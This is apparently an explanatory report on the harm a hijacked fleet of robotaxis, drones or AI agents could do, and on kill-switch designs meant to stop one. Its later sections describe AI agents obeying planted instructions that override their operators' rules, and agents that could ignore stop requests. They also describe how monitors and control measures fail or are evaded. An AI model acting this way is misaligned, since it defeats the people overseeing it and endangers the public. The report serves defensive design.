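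Attackers can also hinder repairs. About a month after the attack on Viasat, a company official said the hackers were still testing its new defences. The CrowdStrike failure was an accident, but within hours criminals were sending its customers fake repair instructions, according to CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. An operator recovering from a hijack would need to give its staff, the police and stranded passengers a way to tell its instructions from an intruder's.

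In other respects, the accidents could make an attack look easier than it is, because CrowdStrike already had permission to change the software on millions of computers and Apollo Go's central service was already connected to every car. An outsider would first have to gain that access without anyone noticing. The accidents show what could happen after that, but not how likely an attacker is to get that far.

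## How much harm a captured fleet could do

Published estimates of the harm from a hijacked fleet range from a street blocked by empty taxis to thousands of deaths. Most are scenarios with no estimate of how many machines an attacker would need. The main exception is a 2019 traffic model of the probability that cars stopped at random will block a road.

### Claims from 2018 to 2026

Brundage, Avin and colleagues warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that one attack could make many robots fail at once if a single server directs them, or if they all run the same AI and encounter the same misleading input. Their worst case was an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons, which might then fire on civilians or on their own side.

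Two of the report's fictional scenarios involve service robots. In one, criminals steal the password of a woman who manages a security robot, so that a buyer can take over the robot. In the other, an assassin uses a cleaning robot to kill a government minister. Only the first is a hijack, because the assassin had bought the robot in a shop.

Brundage and colleagues offered these scenarios as illustrations rather than forecasts, and looked about five years ahead. Nearly nine years later, there is still no well-documented case of an attacker injuring people with a hijacked commercial fleet. The stolen password was the more realistic part, since the Binance thieves also got in through an employee's computer.

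A year after that report, *Kill Switch*, by the American advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, estimated that a rush-hour hack of ordinary internet-connected cars could kill about 3,000 people. The estimate assumed that attackers targeted one model year from a large manufacturer, about three million cars, and that one person would die for every 1,000 cars.

The second assumption accounts for most of the deaths. Consumer Watchdog first used accident statistics to calculate a rate of one death per 4,500 cars, or about 670 deaths. It then raised the rate to allow for malice and overwhelmed emergency services, but had no data on how large that increase should be. Even the lower rate assumes that attackers could make most of the infected cars on the road crash.

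Several claims from 2026 focus more on disruption. The Physical AI Report's *New White Paper Examines the Growing Risk of Deliberate Misuse* (2026) announced a five-tier scale for the misuse of robotaxis, delivery robots and drones, ranging from vandalism and hoaxes to the "state-sponsored network crippling" of a fleet. Even the top tier seems to be mainly about stopping machines. The announcement describes one person who organised fifty people to disable a robotaxi fleet overnight through the operator's public app. It doesn't give the number of cars, so this could mean anything from one blocked street to a citywide shutdown.

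In *無人計程車最大風險是駭客* (2026), the transport engineer Kara Kockelman told Taiwan's Central News Agency that hacking was the biggest risk of driverless cars. She said hacked cars would have to stop until someone fixed the problem. She still thought that driverless cars with proper support could be five or even ten times as safe as human drivers.

Other writers worry more about dangerous movement. Tom's Guide's *How AI worms could threaten cars and drones* (a worm is malicious software that spreads by itself) quotes a warning that a hack "could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior". Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target credentials, cloud services and update channels. Of these three targets, only update channels would usually let attackers make vehicles crash.

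The table ranks the claimed outcomes by severity.

| Outcome | What an attacker would need | Closest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | Customer accounts or false orders | The Moscow taxi jam and the fifty-person prank |
| Gridlock | The ability to stop many vehicles at about the same time | The stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco, neither of which has been linked to an attacker |
| Injuries | Direct control of motion, or a stop in a dangerous place | The mower that pinned a reporter in a test |
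| Mass casualties | Control of motion in many fast or heavy machines, with their safeguards disabled | None |

Gridlock can also lead to deaths without a crash, because stopped cars can delay ambulances, as one did in San Francisco. An estimate that counts only collisions would leave out this harm.

### A model of cars stopped at random

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) examines what would happen if a hack suddenly disabled many cars in moving traffic. It doesn't specify how the hackers got in, since many kinds of attack would leave cars stopped in the road.

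The researchers first simulated a three-lane road that forms a loop, which keeps the number of cars constant. Each simulated driver responds to the distance and speed of the car ahead, and changes lanes when this would help the driver and the neighbouring cars travel closer to their preferred speeds. After 100 seconds of normal driving, the program stops some randomly chosen cars, and the others try to get around them. They varied the traffic from almost empty to bumper-to-bumper, and the share of disabled cars from zero to 100%.

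Traffic stopped completely in about 85% of the simulations. This figure is a poor guide to a realistic attack, because many simulations disabled a large share of the cars. The more useful result is that the outcome depended on the number of disabled cars per kilometre, and hardly at all on how many other cars were on the road.

An ordinary traffic jam grows as more cars arrive. In the simulations, a road closed at the moment of the hack if disabled cars happened to line up across all its lanes. Physicists use the term percolation for this kind of effect, in which scattered obstacles join into a barrier. Vivek and colleagues derived a formula for its probability:

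P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(ℓ−1) · (2 − s/L)^(ℓ−1)]^((L·ρ)^ℓ)

- P is the probability that disabled cars block every lane somewhere on the road.
- L is the length of the road.
- ℓ is the number of lanes.
- ρ is the number of disabled cars per kilometre in each lane.
- s is the smallest distance, measured along the road between the centres of two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes, that lets another car pass between them. The researchers set it at 14 metres, twice the space one car takes up in dense traffic.

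The formula builds on the case of two neighbouring lanes with one disabled car in each. If each car is equally likely to be anywhere along the road, the chance that they are less than s apart is (s/L) · (2 − s/L). A road with ℓ lanes has ℓ − 1 pairs of neighbouring lanes, and the disabled cars have to be close together in every pair, so the formula raises this chance to the power ℓ − 1.

Each lane contains L·ρ disabled cars, so there are (L·ρ)^ℓ ways to choose one from each lane. The expression in square brackets is the chance that one such combination leaves a gap. Raising it to the power (L·ρ)^ℓ gives the chance that every combination leaves a gap, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of a blockage.

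If a two-lane road 1 kilometre long has six disabled cars in each lane, any pair of them, one from each lane, has a 2.8% chance of blocking the road (0.014 × 1.986). The chance that none of the 36 pairs blocks it is 0.972^36, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that the road is blocked. Vivek and colleagues give about 60% for this density of disabled cars, which is less than 5% of the cars in bumper-to-bumper traffic.

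The formula matched the simulations very closely, even though it treats the pairs as independent and many of them share a car. The team also tested it on a US Department of Transportation dataset of real drivers' movements along a road. They picked cars at random, treated them as disabled and checked whether they would have blocked the road. The formula again explained more than 99% of the variation.

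This second test supports the model's assumption about how cars are spread along a road, but it doesn't show how people would behave after a hack. Some might drive over a kerb or push a disabled car aside, which the model doesn't allow.

### Why splitting up a fleet helps so much

Compartmentalisation reduces the chance of a blockage by much more than it reduces the number of disabled cars. Suppose an operator divides its fleet into four equal groups, so that a breach disables only a quarter as many cars. The two-lane road then averages 1.5 disabled cars per lane instead of six. The number of pairs falls by a factor of 16, from 36 to 2.25, and the chance of a blockage falls from 64% to about 6%.

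Dividing the fleet helps even more on wider roads, because a blockage needs a disabled car in every lane. On a three-lane road with the same density, the formula gives a 15% chance of a blockage for the undivided fleet and about 0.3% for a single group.

These figures assume that the four groups are mixed together on the same roads. If each group served a different part of the city, a breach would spare the rest of the city, but it would disable just as many cars per kilometre in the affected district as before, and the chance of a blockage there would still be 64%. In Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), Vivek made the related recommendation that hackers should not be able to disable neighbouring cars at the same time.

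Vivek and colleagues considered a city whose internet-connected cars were split among 20 separate networks, each connecting 5% of them. They estimated a less than 10% chance that a breach of one network would break up the city's road system. An attacker could still breach several networks, but that would take more work and give the defenders more chances to notice. The benefit also depends on the networks being truly separate, because an attacker could breach all 20 with one administrator password if they shared it.

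### Manhattan and today's robotaxis

The researchers then applied the formula to a map of Manhattan. They blocked each street at random, with a probability based on its length and number of lanes, and checked which junctions drivers could still reach from one another.

| Disabled cars per kilometre per lane | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Up to about 10 | Small areas become cut off, but nearly all hospitals and fire stations remain accessible |
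| About 13 | The street network breaks into separate pieces of similar size |
| About 20 or more | Almost every road is blocked |

A density of 13 is about 10% of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's streets, or about 30% of those on the road in moderate traffic. According to Georgia Tech, stalling 10% of cars at rush hour would keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly, and stalling 20% would stop traffic completely.

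In simulations of Manhattan, more than 95% of street segments stayed open with up to about 2,500 disabled cars. But in one simulation, 2,500 disabled cars blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

No robotaxi fleet is that large in any city with a published count. Waymo has more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, and Apollo Go had more than 1,000 in Wuhan before its outage. Both fleets are also spread more thinly, over areas much larger than Manhattan. By this model, a hijacker who stopped every robotaxi in either place at random would not split the city into pieces.

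If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and the San Francisco area keeps its present share of about 30%, that area will have around 6,000 of them. They would still be more spread out than the cars in the model, but a hijacker could block many more streets than one could today.

A hijacked carmaker would be a bigger problem than a hijacked robotaxi company. Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each accounted for about a tenth of the cars registered in New York State when Vivek and colleagues did their study. Their model puts the chance of citywide disruption above 40% if hackers disabled all the cars from one of these companies at rush hour, and above 95% if they disabled the cars from two. Tesla's 2017 flaw showed that a carmaker's server could accept commands from an outsider, Jason Hughes, though he did not show that he could stop cars in traffic.

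Cities should take little reassurance from the thresholds, because they describe streets that are completely impassable. A car that blocks one lane of a busy road slows everyone behind it, even if they can get past. About 100 stopped robotaxis caused serious trouble in Wuhan, and several dozen taxis jammed part of a main road in Moscow.

Vivek and colleagues found the same slowing in a follow-up paper, *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, which used a separate simulation to follow traffic over time. In the simulation, delays spread from blocked roads to neighbouring areas, and even a small share of disabled cars caused significant gridlock if they stayed in place long enough. The harm therefore depends on how long the cars take to clear as well as how many there are.

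Peter Yunker, who co-led the original study, told Georgia Tech that a real attack might need fewer cars than the model suggests. The model leaves out traffic that spills over from blocked roads, panic, and attackers who choose which cars to stop. He also expected cities without a regular grid, such as Boston and Los Angeles, to do worse, because drivers there have fewer alternative routes.

The model overstates the damage from a small attack because its formula gives every one-lane street a 100% chance of a blockage if any car in the city is disabled, even when most such streets would contain no disabled cars. This matters little in a huge attack. The model also assumes that nobody tows or restarts the disabled cars. The researchers made no claim about how likely such a hack is.

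### The dispute about power grids

Researchers have had a similar argument about hacked household appliances, which could threaten an electricity grid if many changed their power use together. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated attacks using high-power internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and heaters, and found that the attacks could cause local power cuts and, in the worst cases, large-scale blackouts.

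Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019) that the grid's existing protections would prevent most of this. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, for example, automatic equipment keeps the generators running by cutting off selected groups of customers, while sparing hospitals and other critical users.

Huang and colleagues modelled these protections in detail on a large regional grid in North America, including how long each device takes to react. The attack conditions from the earlier work caused no blackout there. Stronger attacks could force controlled power cuts or split the grid into separate sections, but collapsing the whole system was very difficult. The two teams used different grids, so the reply doesn't prove that every grid would hold, but it shows that a prediction of disaster can depend heavily on whether the model includes these protections.

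The same criticism applies to the traffic model, which leaves out tow trucks, police and the operator's efforts to recover its cars. But these defences are much weaker than a power grid's, because protective equipment on a grid acts automatically, often within seconds, whereas someone usually has to go out and move a stranded car.

### Could a hijacked fleet kill hundreds of people?

The argument that a hijacked fleet could cause mass casualties depends on four premises:

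1. Some fleets are large, and their machines run the same software.
2. An attacker could control how the machines move, as well as where they go.
3. The attacker could make many of them act at the same time.
4. Nobody could respond quickly enough to prevent most of the harm.

Gridlock doesn't require the second premise, which is why it is much easier to cause.

Today's very large fleets consist of machines that can't do much physical damage, such as the more than one million Shark vacuum cleaners. Fleets of dangerous machines are still fairly small, and Waymo has only about 4,000 cars.

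Consumer Watchdog's assumptions allow a rough estimate of deaths from a hijacked robotaxi fleet. It assumed that about 7% of cars would be on the road during the attack, so its rate of one death per 1,000 cars is equivalent to one per 70 cars in traffic. At that rate, hijacking 4,000 robotaxis while all of them were driving would cause about 57 deaths, and hijacking 20,000 would cause about 290. The rate is little better than a guess, but it suggests that a robotaxi fleet would have to grow much larger before thousands of deaths became plausible.

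Ordinary connected cars support the premise better, because more than a million of them can share a flaw, as the recall after the Jeep hack showed. Consumer Watchdog acknowledges that an attack on one make would probably not work on another, and that no carmaker had more than 20% of the American market. That variety protects the country's traffic as a whole, but a fifth of American cars is still a very large number.

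Consumer drones are even more uniform. Brundage and colleagues reported that DJI had about 70% of the world market. But they wrote that this concentration could also let a government improve the security of most drones by setting standards for a few manufacturers.

For robotaxis, the weakest premise is that a hijacker could control the cars' motion, because taking over the fleet server should not by itself disable the cars' own collision avoidance. Even where remote driving is possible, a speed limit enforced by the car would greatly reduce the danger, because a car at 10 miles per hour has one thirty-sixth of the kinetic energy it has at 60.

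These limits protect people much less if the attacker has reached the update channel. Some machines, such as Yarbo's mower, have few limits to begin with.

Drones can fall on people or fly into things, but their batteries limit how far they can travel and how much they can carry. Brundage and colleagues noted that an attacker who wants to use a drone as a weapon also has to obtain a dangerous payload, and that many countries restrict access to explosives. An attacker who hijacks a drone remotely from another country still has to obtain that payload.

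Limited battery life does less to prevent gridlock than to prevent collisions. A robotaxi with a flat battery can no longer hit anyone, but it can still block a road and is harder to move.

Attackers have already disabled many machines at nearly the same time, as in the attack on Viasat's modems. But in the public cases of remote control over movement, researchers drove one or a few machines at a time.

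Making thousands of vehicles move dangerously would be harder than making them stop. The vehicles would be on different roads in different traffic, and no human team could steer them all, so the attackers would need software to do it. They would also have to develop and test that software without alerting the operator. Capturing the update channel would reduce the difficulty, because the attackers could use it to send the same software to every vehicle.

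**Slow response.** Operators have responded slowly both to accidents, as in Wuhan and San Francisco, and to attacks, as at Binance.

A deliberate series of crashes would attract attention much faster than a strange pattern of trips. Police could close roads, and the operator could shut down its server. But the first crashes might cause most of the deaths, before anyone understood what was happening. A faster response would help more against gridlock, which gets worse the longer the cars stay in place. Preventing mass casualties depends more on safeguards already in the vehicles when the attack begins.

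### Easier ways to cause harm

Even if all four premises were true, an attacker would still have to choose this method. A terrorist who wants to kill people with a vehicle can drive one, which takes no hacking skill and doesn't depend on a flaw that the company might fix the day before the attack. The assassin in the 2018 report also found it easier to buy a robot than to hijack one.

Criminals who use drones seem to have made a similar choice, since a gang that can hire a pilot has little reason to break into a delivery company's server. Europol's Innovation Lab published a report on crime and unmanned systems in December 2025 (Riehle 2026, *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*). Futurism's *Crimes of the Future* quotes the report's finding that some drone pilots sell their services to criminals online.

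Consumer Watchdog replies that hacking is cheap, works from abroad and is hard to trace. It puts the price of a vulnerability at only a few tens of thousands of dollars, based on what carmakers pay researchers for reporting one. That probably understates the cost of an attack, because a researcher can earn the reward by describing a flaw, while an attacker needs a method that works on thousands of vehicles and stays secret until it is used.

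The reply is more convincing when the attacker is a government. A government can afford the work, may want to deny responsibility, and can gain from disruption even if nobody dies. The attack on Viasat fits this description. At the start of a war, a government could slow an enemy's emergency services by stopping vehicles, without defeating the software that keeps them from crashing.

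## Kill switches that an attacker can neither use nor block

An operator needs a way to stop a hijacked fleet, whatever the attacker's goal. A kill switch is any mechanism that stops a fleet or an agent from acting, whether by cutting power, halting motion, revoking credentials or blocking market access. But a mass stop can block a city, as the Wuhan outage did, and a badly designed switch gives an attacker another way to trigger a mass stop.

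### Two ways to fail

A kill switch fails if an attacker can trigger it when the fleet should be running (a false stop) or keep it from working when the fleet should stop (a blocked stop). Defending against one often makes the other easier.

Suppose a robotaxi company's only kill switch is a stop message that one manager can send from headquarters. Anyone who steals that manager's password can stop every car. If the company requires three managers to approve the message, a thief needs three passwords, but an attacker can now block the stop by cutting off a few managers' phones.

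The cars also need a rule for when the link to headquarters fails. If they keep driving, an attacker can block a stop command by cutting the link, but if they stop, an attacker can cut the link to cause a false stop. Encryption doesn't solve this, because it can prove who sent a message but can't make the message arrive.

An operator can at least reduce the harm from a false stop by having the machines stop somewhere sensible, and the harm from a blocked stop by building limits into each machine that keep working without any message. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists off-switches among subjects that need research. It also warns that it is hard to verify whether emergency mechanisms will withstand human error and exploitation by increasingly capable AI.

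### Choosing a safe state

The best safe state for a car is usually parked off the road. The car can get there without help only if its sensors and driving software still work and it already has a map of suitable places to park. An operator who suspects that an attacker has altered the driving software can't trust that software to park the car. Braking in the lane with the hazard lights on may then be the best option, although this is dangerous on an expressway. A robotaxi therefore needs more than one safe state and a rule for choosing between them. Passengers should be able to get out, and police should be able to move the car, without help from the fleet server.

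A drone can't pull over like a car. Mejias and Roberts (2026), in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, point out that an autonomous aircraft in trouble has to find possible landing sites, judge which carries the least risk to people, and then reach it, perhaps with a fault on board. Simpler drones hover, fly home, land where they are or cut their motors. Hovering works only until the battery runs down. Flying home requires a correct position, which the drone won't have if someone is forging its satellite signals. Landing straight down is easier but may put the drone on a road or in a crowd.

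Cutting the motors stops a drone from flying away, but the falling drone can still hit someone. In March 2025 one drone in a swarm of 540 over Durham, England, climbed out of its permitted area because of false position and height estimates, possibly caused by a worn motor. Its motors cut out automatically at 196 metres. According to the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, the drone landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the ground the organisers kept clear.

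The software behind these safe states can also be faulty. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) found logic errors in open-source drone autopilots, including one that kept a drone from pausing properly on command. Another let a drone fly into a no-fly zone on its way home, because the autopilot used the stored home position without checking its location. The *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (2025) describes a standard test of the return-home function, in which the tester flies the drone out along a line with markers every 100 metres, orders it home and has it land at its recorded starting point. The test covers ordinary conditions, without an attacker.

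Walking robots fall over if someone cuts the power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a Siemens study, notes that safety standards for industrial machines generally assume that a machine without power is harmless. A humanoid's safe state is standing still, which takes power and working balance software. If the order to stop arrives in mid-step, the robot usually has to finish the step first. The study used a Unitree G1 EDU, the model in which Olivier Laflamme had found a way to take over the computer that controls movement. An attacker with that access might be able to prevent the safe stop or make the robot fall instead.

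When its kill switch is triggered, a trading agent should normally cancel its unfilled orders and open no new positions. Existing positions are harder to handle. Selling everything at once can push the price down and lock in a loss. Closing positions can also leave the owner more exposed, because some positions offset others. If an agent owns $10 million of shares and has sold $10 million of futures as insurance, closing only the futures leaves the owner fully exposed to a fall in the shares. The safest default is probably to freeze the account and let a person reduce the positions gradually, within loss limits the owner set in advance.

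### The designs side by side

| Design | What triggers it | What it acts on | Attacker it resists | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard limits | Measured speed, position or force | Motors | Anyone sending remote orders | False sensor data or replaced software |
| Dead-man signal | A missing permission message | Motors or computers | Someone who cuts the link to keep a fleet running | Jamming causes a mass stop |
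| Separate stop channel | An order from a second system | Motor power | An intruder in the fleet server | Staff, networks or suppliers common to both systems |
| k-of-n authorisation | Approval by k of n key holders | Any order that needs approval | A thief with fewer than k keys | Unreachable holders, or one weakness common to many keys |
| Credential revocation | An alarm, an order or an expiry time | Access to accounts | Someone using copied tokens | Late detection or forgotten tokens |
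| Broker or exchange cut-off | Losses, order size or a request | Orders to trade | An intruder who controls the trading firm's computers | Trades made elsewhere |
| Signed, staged updates | A bad signature or trouble in an early group | Installation of software | An intruder in the update server | Malicious code that the company itself signs |
| Compartmentalisation | Nothing, since it is always in place | The reach of every order | A thief with one group's credentials | A flaw or supplier common to all groups |

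None of these designs should depend on the agent's cooperation, because an agent under an attacker's control may ignore a request to stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) describes stop messages that researchers placed in web pages, which work only if the agent obeys them. Rules that an operator writes into an agent's instructions have the same weakness. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that keeps its rules of behaviour in a text file and adds them to the model's input at every step. A planted instruction can override these rules because the model has to interpret both.

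A switch is more reliable if it acts on something the agent needs. The small research vehicle in *OpenPodcar2* (2026) has a relay, an electrically operated switch, that cuts power to the drive motors whatever the software is doing. The equivalent for a software agent is to cancel its credentials or shut down the computers it runs on, and the operator may have to do both if someone has copied them. The Singapore document discusses chips that would refuse to run a job that fails an authentication check, but says that building them into real systems is still a difficult engineering problem.

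### Limits inside the machine

An onboard limit restricts a machine's speed, the area it may enter or the force it may use. It resists an attacker best if no remote message can change it, not even one from the operator. But a technician may then have to visit every machine to correct a mistake in the limit.

Many such systems use the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, often a neural network, normally runs the machine. When necessary, a monitor switches control to a much simpler controller that can slow or stop the machine. Engineers can check the simple controller thoroughly because it does so little.

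*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled rover built with this design. Its computer had two isolated parts, one with internet access that ran the neural network and one without it that ran the monitor and the safe controller. Only the offline part could command the motors. As the rover approached a wall, the safe controller limited it to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue.

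The researchers simulated an attack by raising the maximum speed the neural network could request from 1 metre per second to 2. The rover still completed a course of about 20 metres without a collision, and the safe controller slowed it wherever the walls were close. In another run, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the system triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. Nesti and colleagues concede that their simulated attack may not count as a proper cyberattack, because they changed a setting they had made adjustable for the purpose. Nobody tried to break the isolation between the two parts, on which the design depends.

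A simple controller can also be too cautious. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues simulated a self-driving car whose neural network failed to notice an obstacle. When the obstacle was in its lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without a safety layer and in none with one. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the car finished all ten routes without a safety layer but only one with the basic safety layer, because it kept making emergency stops. A fleet that brakes this readily could block city roads without any attacker.

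Bansal and colleagues raised the success rate to seven in ten by letting the safety layer use the neural network's estimate of where the lanes were. They prove that this preserves the original guarantee, which covers cases where the network misses an obstacle, provided that obstacles are stationary and the sensors and everything else work. Those conditions are reasonable for accidents, but an attacker who controlled the neural network could also falsify the lanes. Against a hijacker, the version that stops too often is probably safer.

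Area limits also did well in a small test. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes drones that took orders from language models. On a mission that asked for a flight outside the permitted zone, the drone left the zone in 9 of 30 trials when the connecting software had no geofence (a boundary enforced by software), and in none with the team's own software, which had one. The developers did all the testing themselves. Their checks ran on the server that relayed the model's commands, so they might not stop an attacker who captured that server. A boundary stored in the drone would still restrain that attacker, as long as the drone knew where it was.

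### Dead-man signals and jamming

A dead-man signal is a message sent regularly to give a machine permission to keep running. If the messages stop, the machine enters its safe state, so an attacker can't keep a captured machine running by cutting it off from its operator. The name comes from train controls that the driver has to keep holding.

The signal has to come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. If the fleet server sends it, an intruder in that server can keep sending it while the operator tries to stop the cars.

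The rescue robot in *Athena* (2026) has a handheld stop device that sends its state over three radio links, normally up to 20 times a second. If the robot receives nothing on any of the links for 300 milliseconds, it cuts power to the motors. Using three links makes it less likely that interference on one will stop the robot needlessly.

Ding and colleagues broke the connection to their humanoid in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill in all 12 trials, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, and could move again only after a person reset the system. They have not yet measured how often the link would cause needless stops, which matters at least as much in a large fleet.

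Someone who jams a dead-man signal, drowning it out with radio noise, can stop every machine within range without stealing any credentials. Drone shows have had a similar problem with satellite positioning, since many of their drones land automatically when they lose a reliable position. At the Vivid Sydney festival in May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones fell, most of them into the harbour, according to SBS News. The operator, Skymagic, blamed a change in the radio environment after take-off that made positions less accurate and triggered emergency landings. Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* quoted the company as saying that early indications showed no foul play. Nobody reported an injury.

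On 4 July 2024, 55 of 200 drones fell during a show at SeaTac, near Seattle. They should have returned to their launch point after a signal disruption, but Flying's *Questions Remain After July Fourth Drone Show Falls Apart* reported the operator's account that several had started emergency landings after losing GPS. Liberty Times Net's *Massive drone show destroyed by jamming* (2024) described a case closer to an attack later that year in Quanzhou, China, where the authorities jammed an unannounced camera drone and brought down display drones as well.

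A longer permission makes jamming less effective. If each message allows a car to drive for ten minutes and a new one arrives every few seconds, a jammer has to cut the car off for nearly ten minutes to stop it. But an attacker who has captured the car can keep it running for up to ten minutes by blocking messages to it, so a limit that gives more protection against jamming also gives this attacker more time. A factory robot beside a worker needs a limit well under a second, while a robotaxi that can still avoid collisions could have several minutes, enough to leave an expressway. Giving cars slightly different limits would keep them from all looking for a parking place at once.

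### A separate stop channel

A separate stop channel uses a different server, different credentials and, ideally, a different network from the ones that run the fleet, so an intruder who has taken over the fleet server can't control the stop. The channel should be able to carry only stop orders, so that someone who captures it can cause a false stop but can't drive anything.

The receiver also needs a direct connection to the motors. *ZeloS* (2025) describes an automated research vehicle with two layers of stopping mechanisms. In the ordinary layer, a central program stops the vehicle if a component fails or an expected message is late, and each drive unit stops itself if it no longer receives commands. The second layer works independently of the first and removes torque from the motors through a certified wireless emergency stop or a button on the vehicle.

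This works well in a laboratory where someone stands nearby with a transmitter. The Athena team's device reached a little over 70 metres in the open and about 20 metres through obstacles, which is too short for a fleet spread across a city. A robotaxi company would probably have to use a mobile or satellite network, and if the ordinary link used the same network, a single outage or jammer could disable both links. An administrator who manages both systems from one laptop can also undermine their separation.

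No robotaxi operator appears to have published a test in which it stopped its cars through a second channel while a simulated intruder controlled the fleet server. Ten cars on a closed track would be enough for such a test.

### Three approvals out of five

Under k-of-n authorisation, an order is valid only if at least k of n key holders approve it. Suppose an operator gives keys to five people and requires three of them to approve a stop. Each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, and each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable when the operator needs them. For now, assume these events are independent.

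An attacker needs at least three stolen keys. There are ten ways to choose three keys out of five, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five, so the probability that the attacker can issue the order is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

A needed stop fails if at least three holders are unreachable, because only two or fewer are then left to approve it:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

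With a single key holder, the two figures would be 5% and 10%, so the 3-of-5 rule improves on both. Changing the number of approvals while keeping five holders helps with one risk at the expense of the other:

| Approvals needed out of five | Attacker can issue the order | A needed stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

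If any k of n key holders can trigger the switch, an attacker needs k keys to use it and has to silence n − k + 1 holders to block it. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. An operator can make both attacks harder only by adding holders.

Real keys and people are not independent. All five holders may carry the same brand of security key, log in through the same company or sit in the same office. If there were a 1% chance that an attacker breaches the supplier of all five keys and can copy them, the chance of a false order would rise from 0.12% to about 1.1%. A 2% chance of a phone outage that cuts off everyone would raise the chance of a failed stop from 0.86% to about 2.8%. Attackers can also cause such an outage when it suits them.

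An attacker might not even need to steal keys. Three honest holders might approve a false order because a convincing message, apparently from their boss, told them to. Holders should work for different managers, use equipment from different suppliers and have a way to check requests without relying on the fleet's own systems.

Stopping a fleet can reasonably require fewer approvals than restarting it. A safe stop gives the operator time to investigate, while a restart before the intruder is out returns the machines to the attacker. With two approvals to stop and four to restart, a needed stop would fail 0.05% of the time, and there would be a 0.003% chance that an attacker could order a restart. However, there would be a 2.3% chance that an attacker could order a false stop. That is too high for an order that could block a city, but might be acceptable for 50 cars. An operator could require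 one person to stop a single car, two to stop a small group, and three to stop the whole fleet.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a gate for robots that take their plans from a language model, with approval by several key holders included. The user signs a mission that specifies the robot and the permitted actions, objects, area and time. The gate checks every action against the signed mission, and a second gate checks that the action is physically safe. The first check would catch a delivery robot that follows a false sign to the wrong room, which an ordinary collision check would allow.

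In 240 trials, two language models followed planted changes to the mission 109 times, and the gate refused all 109 resulting actions. It also blocked 11 attacks on the signatures and rules. The researchers have not yet tested the gate in a robot or a full simulator. They proved mathematically that an attacker with too few keys can't get an order approved, assuming that the cryptography holds and the attacker can't get the missing keys. The trials didn't measure how quickly people would approve a real stop, and no one seems to have published a drill that measures this for a commercial fleet.

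### Cutting off a software agent

Revoking an agent's credentials works regardless of what the agent or the thief does, because the online service that accepts the credentials is what rejects them. But the operator can only revoke credentials it knows about. After the Drift thefts, eight days passed between the first revocation and the discovery that the attackers also had tokens for email. Google then disabled the connection between Drift and Google Workspace. Larsen and colleagues advised Salesforce customers to set time limits on sessions so that stolen ones would expire automatically.

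Expiring tokens act like a dead-man signal for software. Ge proposes giving each agent a short-lived token that covers only its current subtask. OpenClaw had no such tokens when Ge examined its code in March 2026.

An operator could also revoke credentials automatically when a monitor detects suspicious behaviour. Ge tested such monitoring, using language models to check whether an agent's next action fitted its task. The models blocked 93% to 98.5% of the harmful actions that came from planted instructions or corrupted reference material. In a 100-case test, the complete system intercepted 96% of the attacks and typically added about a second of delay. These attacks were not designed to evade the models, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

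False alarms are a bigger obstacle to automatic revocation. Ge calculates that if one action in a hundred were an attack, only about 23% of the alarms from the best locally run judge would be genuine. An operator who revoked an agent's credentials at every alarm would mostly cut off harmless agents. It makes more sense to block the flagged action and revoke the credentials only after repeated alarms or a human check.

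A broker or exchange can hold the kill switch for trading agents. The broker or exchange can reject new orders and cancel outstanding ones when an account exceeds a limit on losses or order size, even if an intruder controls every computer at the trading firm. This works only if the limit can block orders, which Knight Capital's could not. Many exchanges also offer to cancel a firm's open orders if its connection drops. This is another dead-man signal, so an attacker can trigger it by cutting the connection.

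Each broker or exchange sees only the trades that pass through it. If an agent trades in five places, its owner has to arrange five cut-offs or route everything through one broker. Once a cryptocurrency transfer is final, usually nobody can reverse it, so the cut-off has to act on the service that signs transfers. Binance took hours to bring such a service under control. No public test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how well a cut-off contains a hijacked AI agent, though exchanges may test theirs privately.

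### Updates that a captured server can't forge

Limits that exist only in software are no safer than the channel used to update it. A digital signature lets a machine check that an update came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. But if the signing key is stored on the update server, an intruder there can sign any update.

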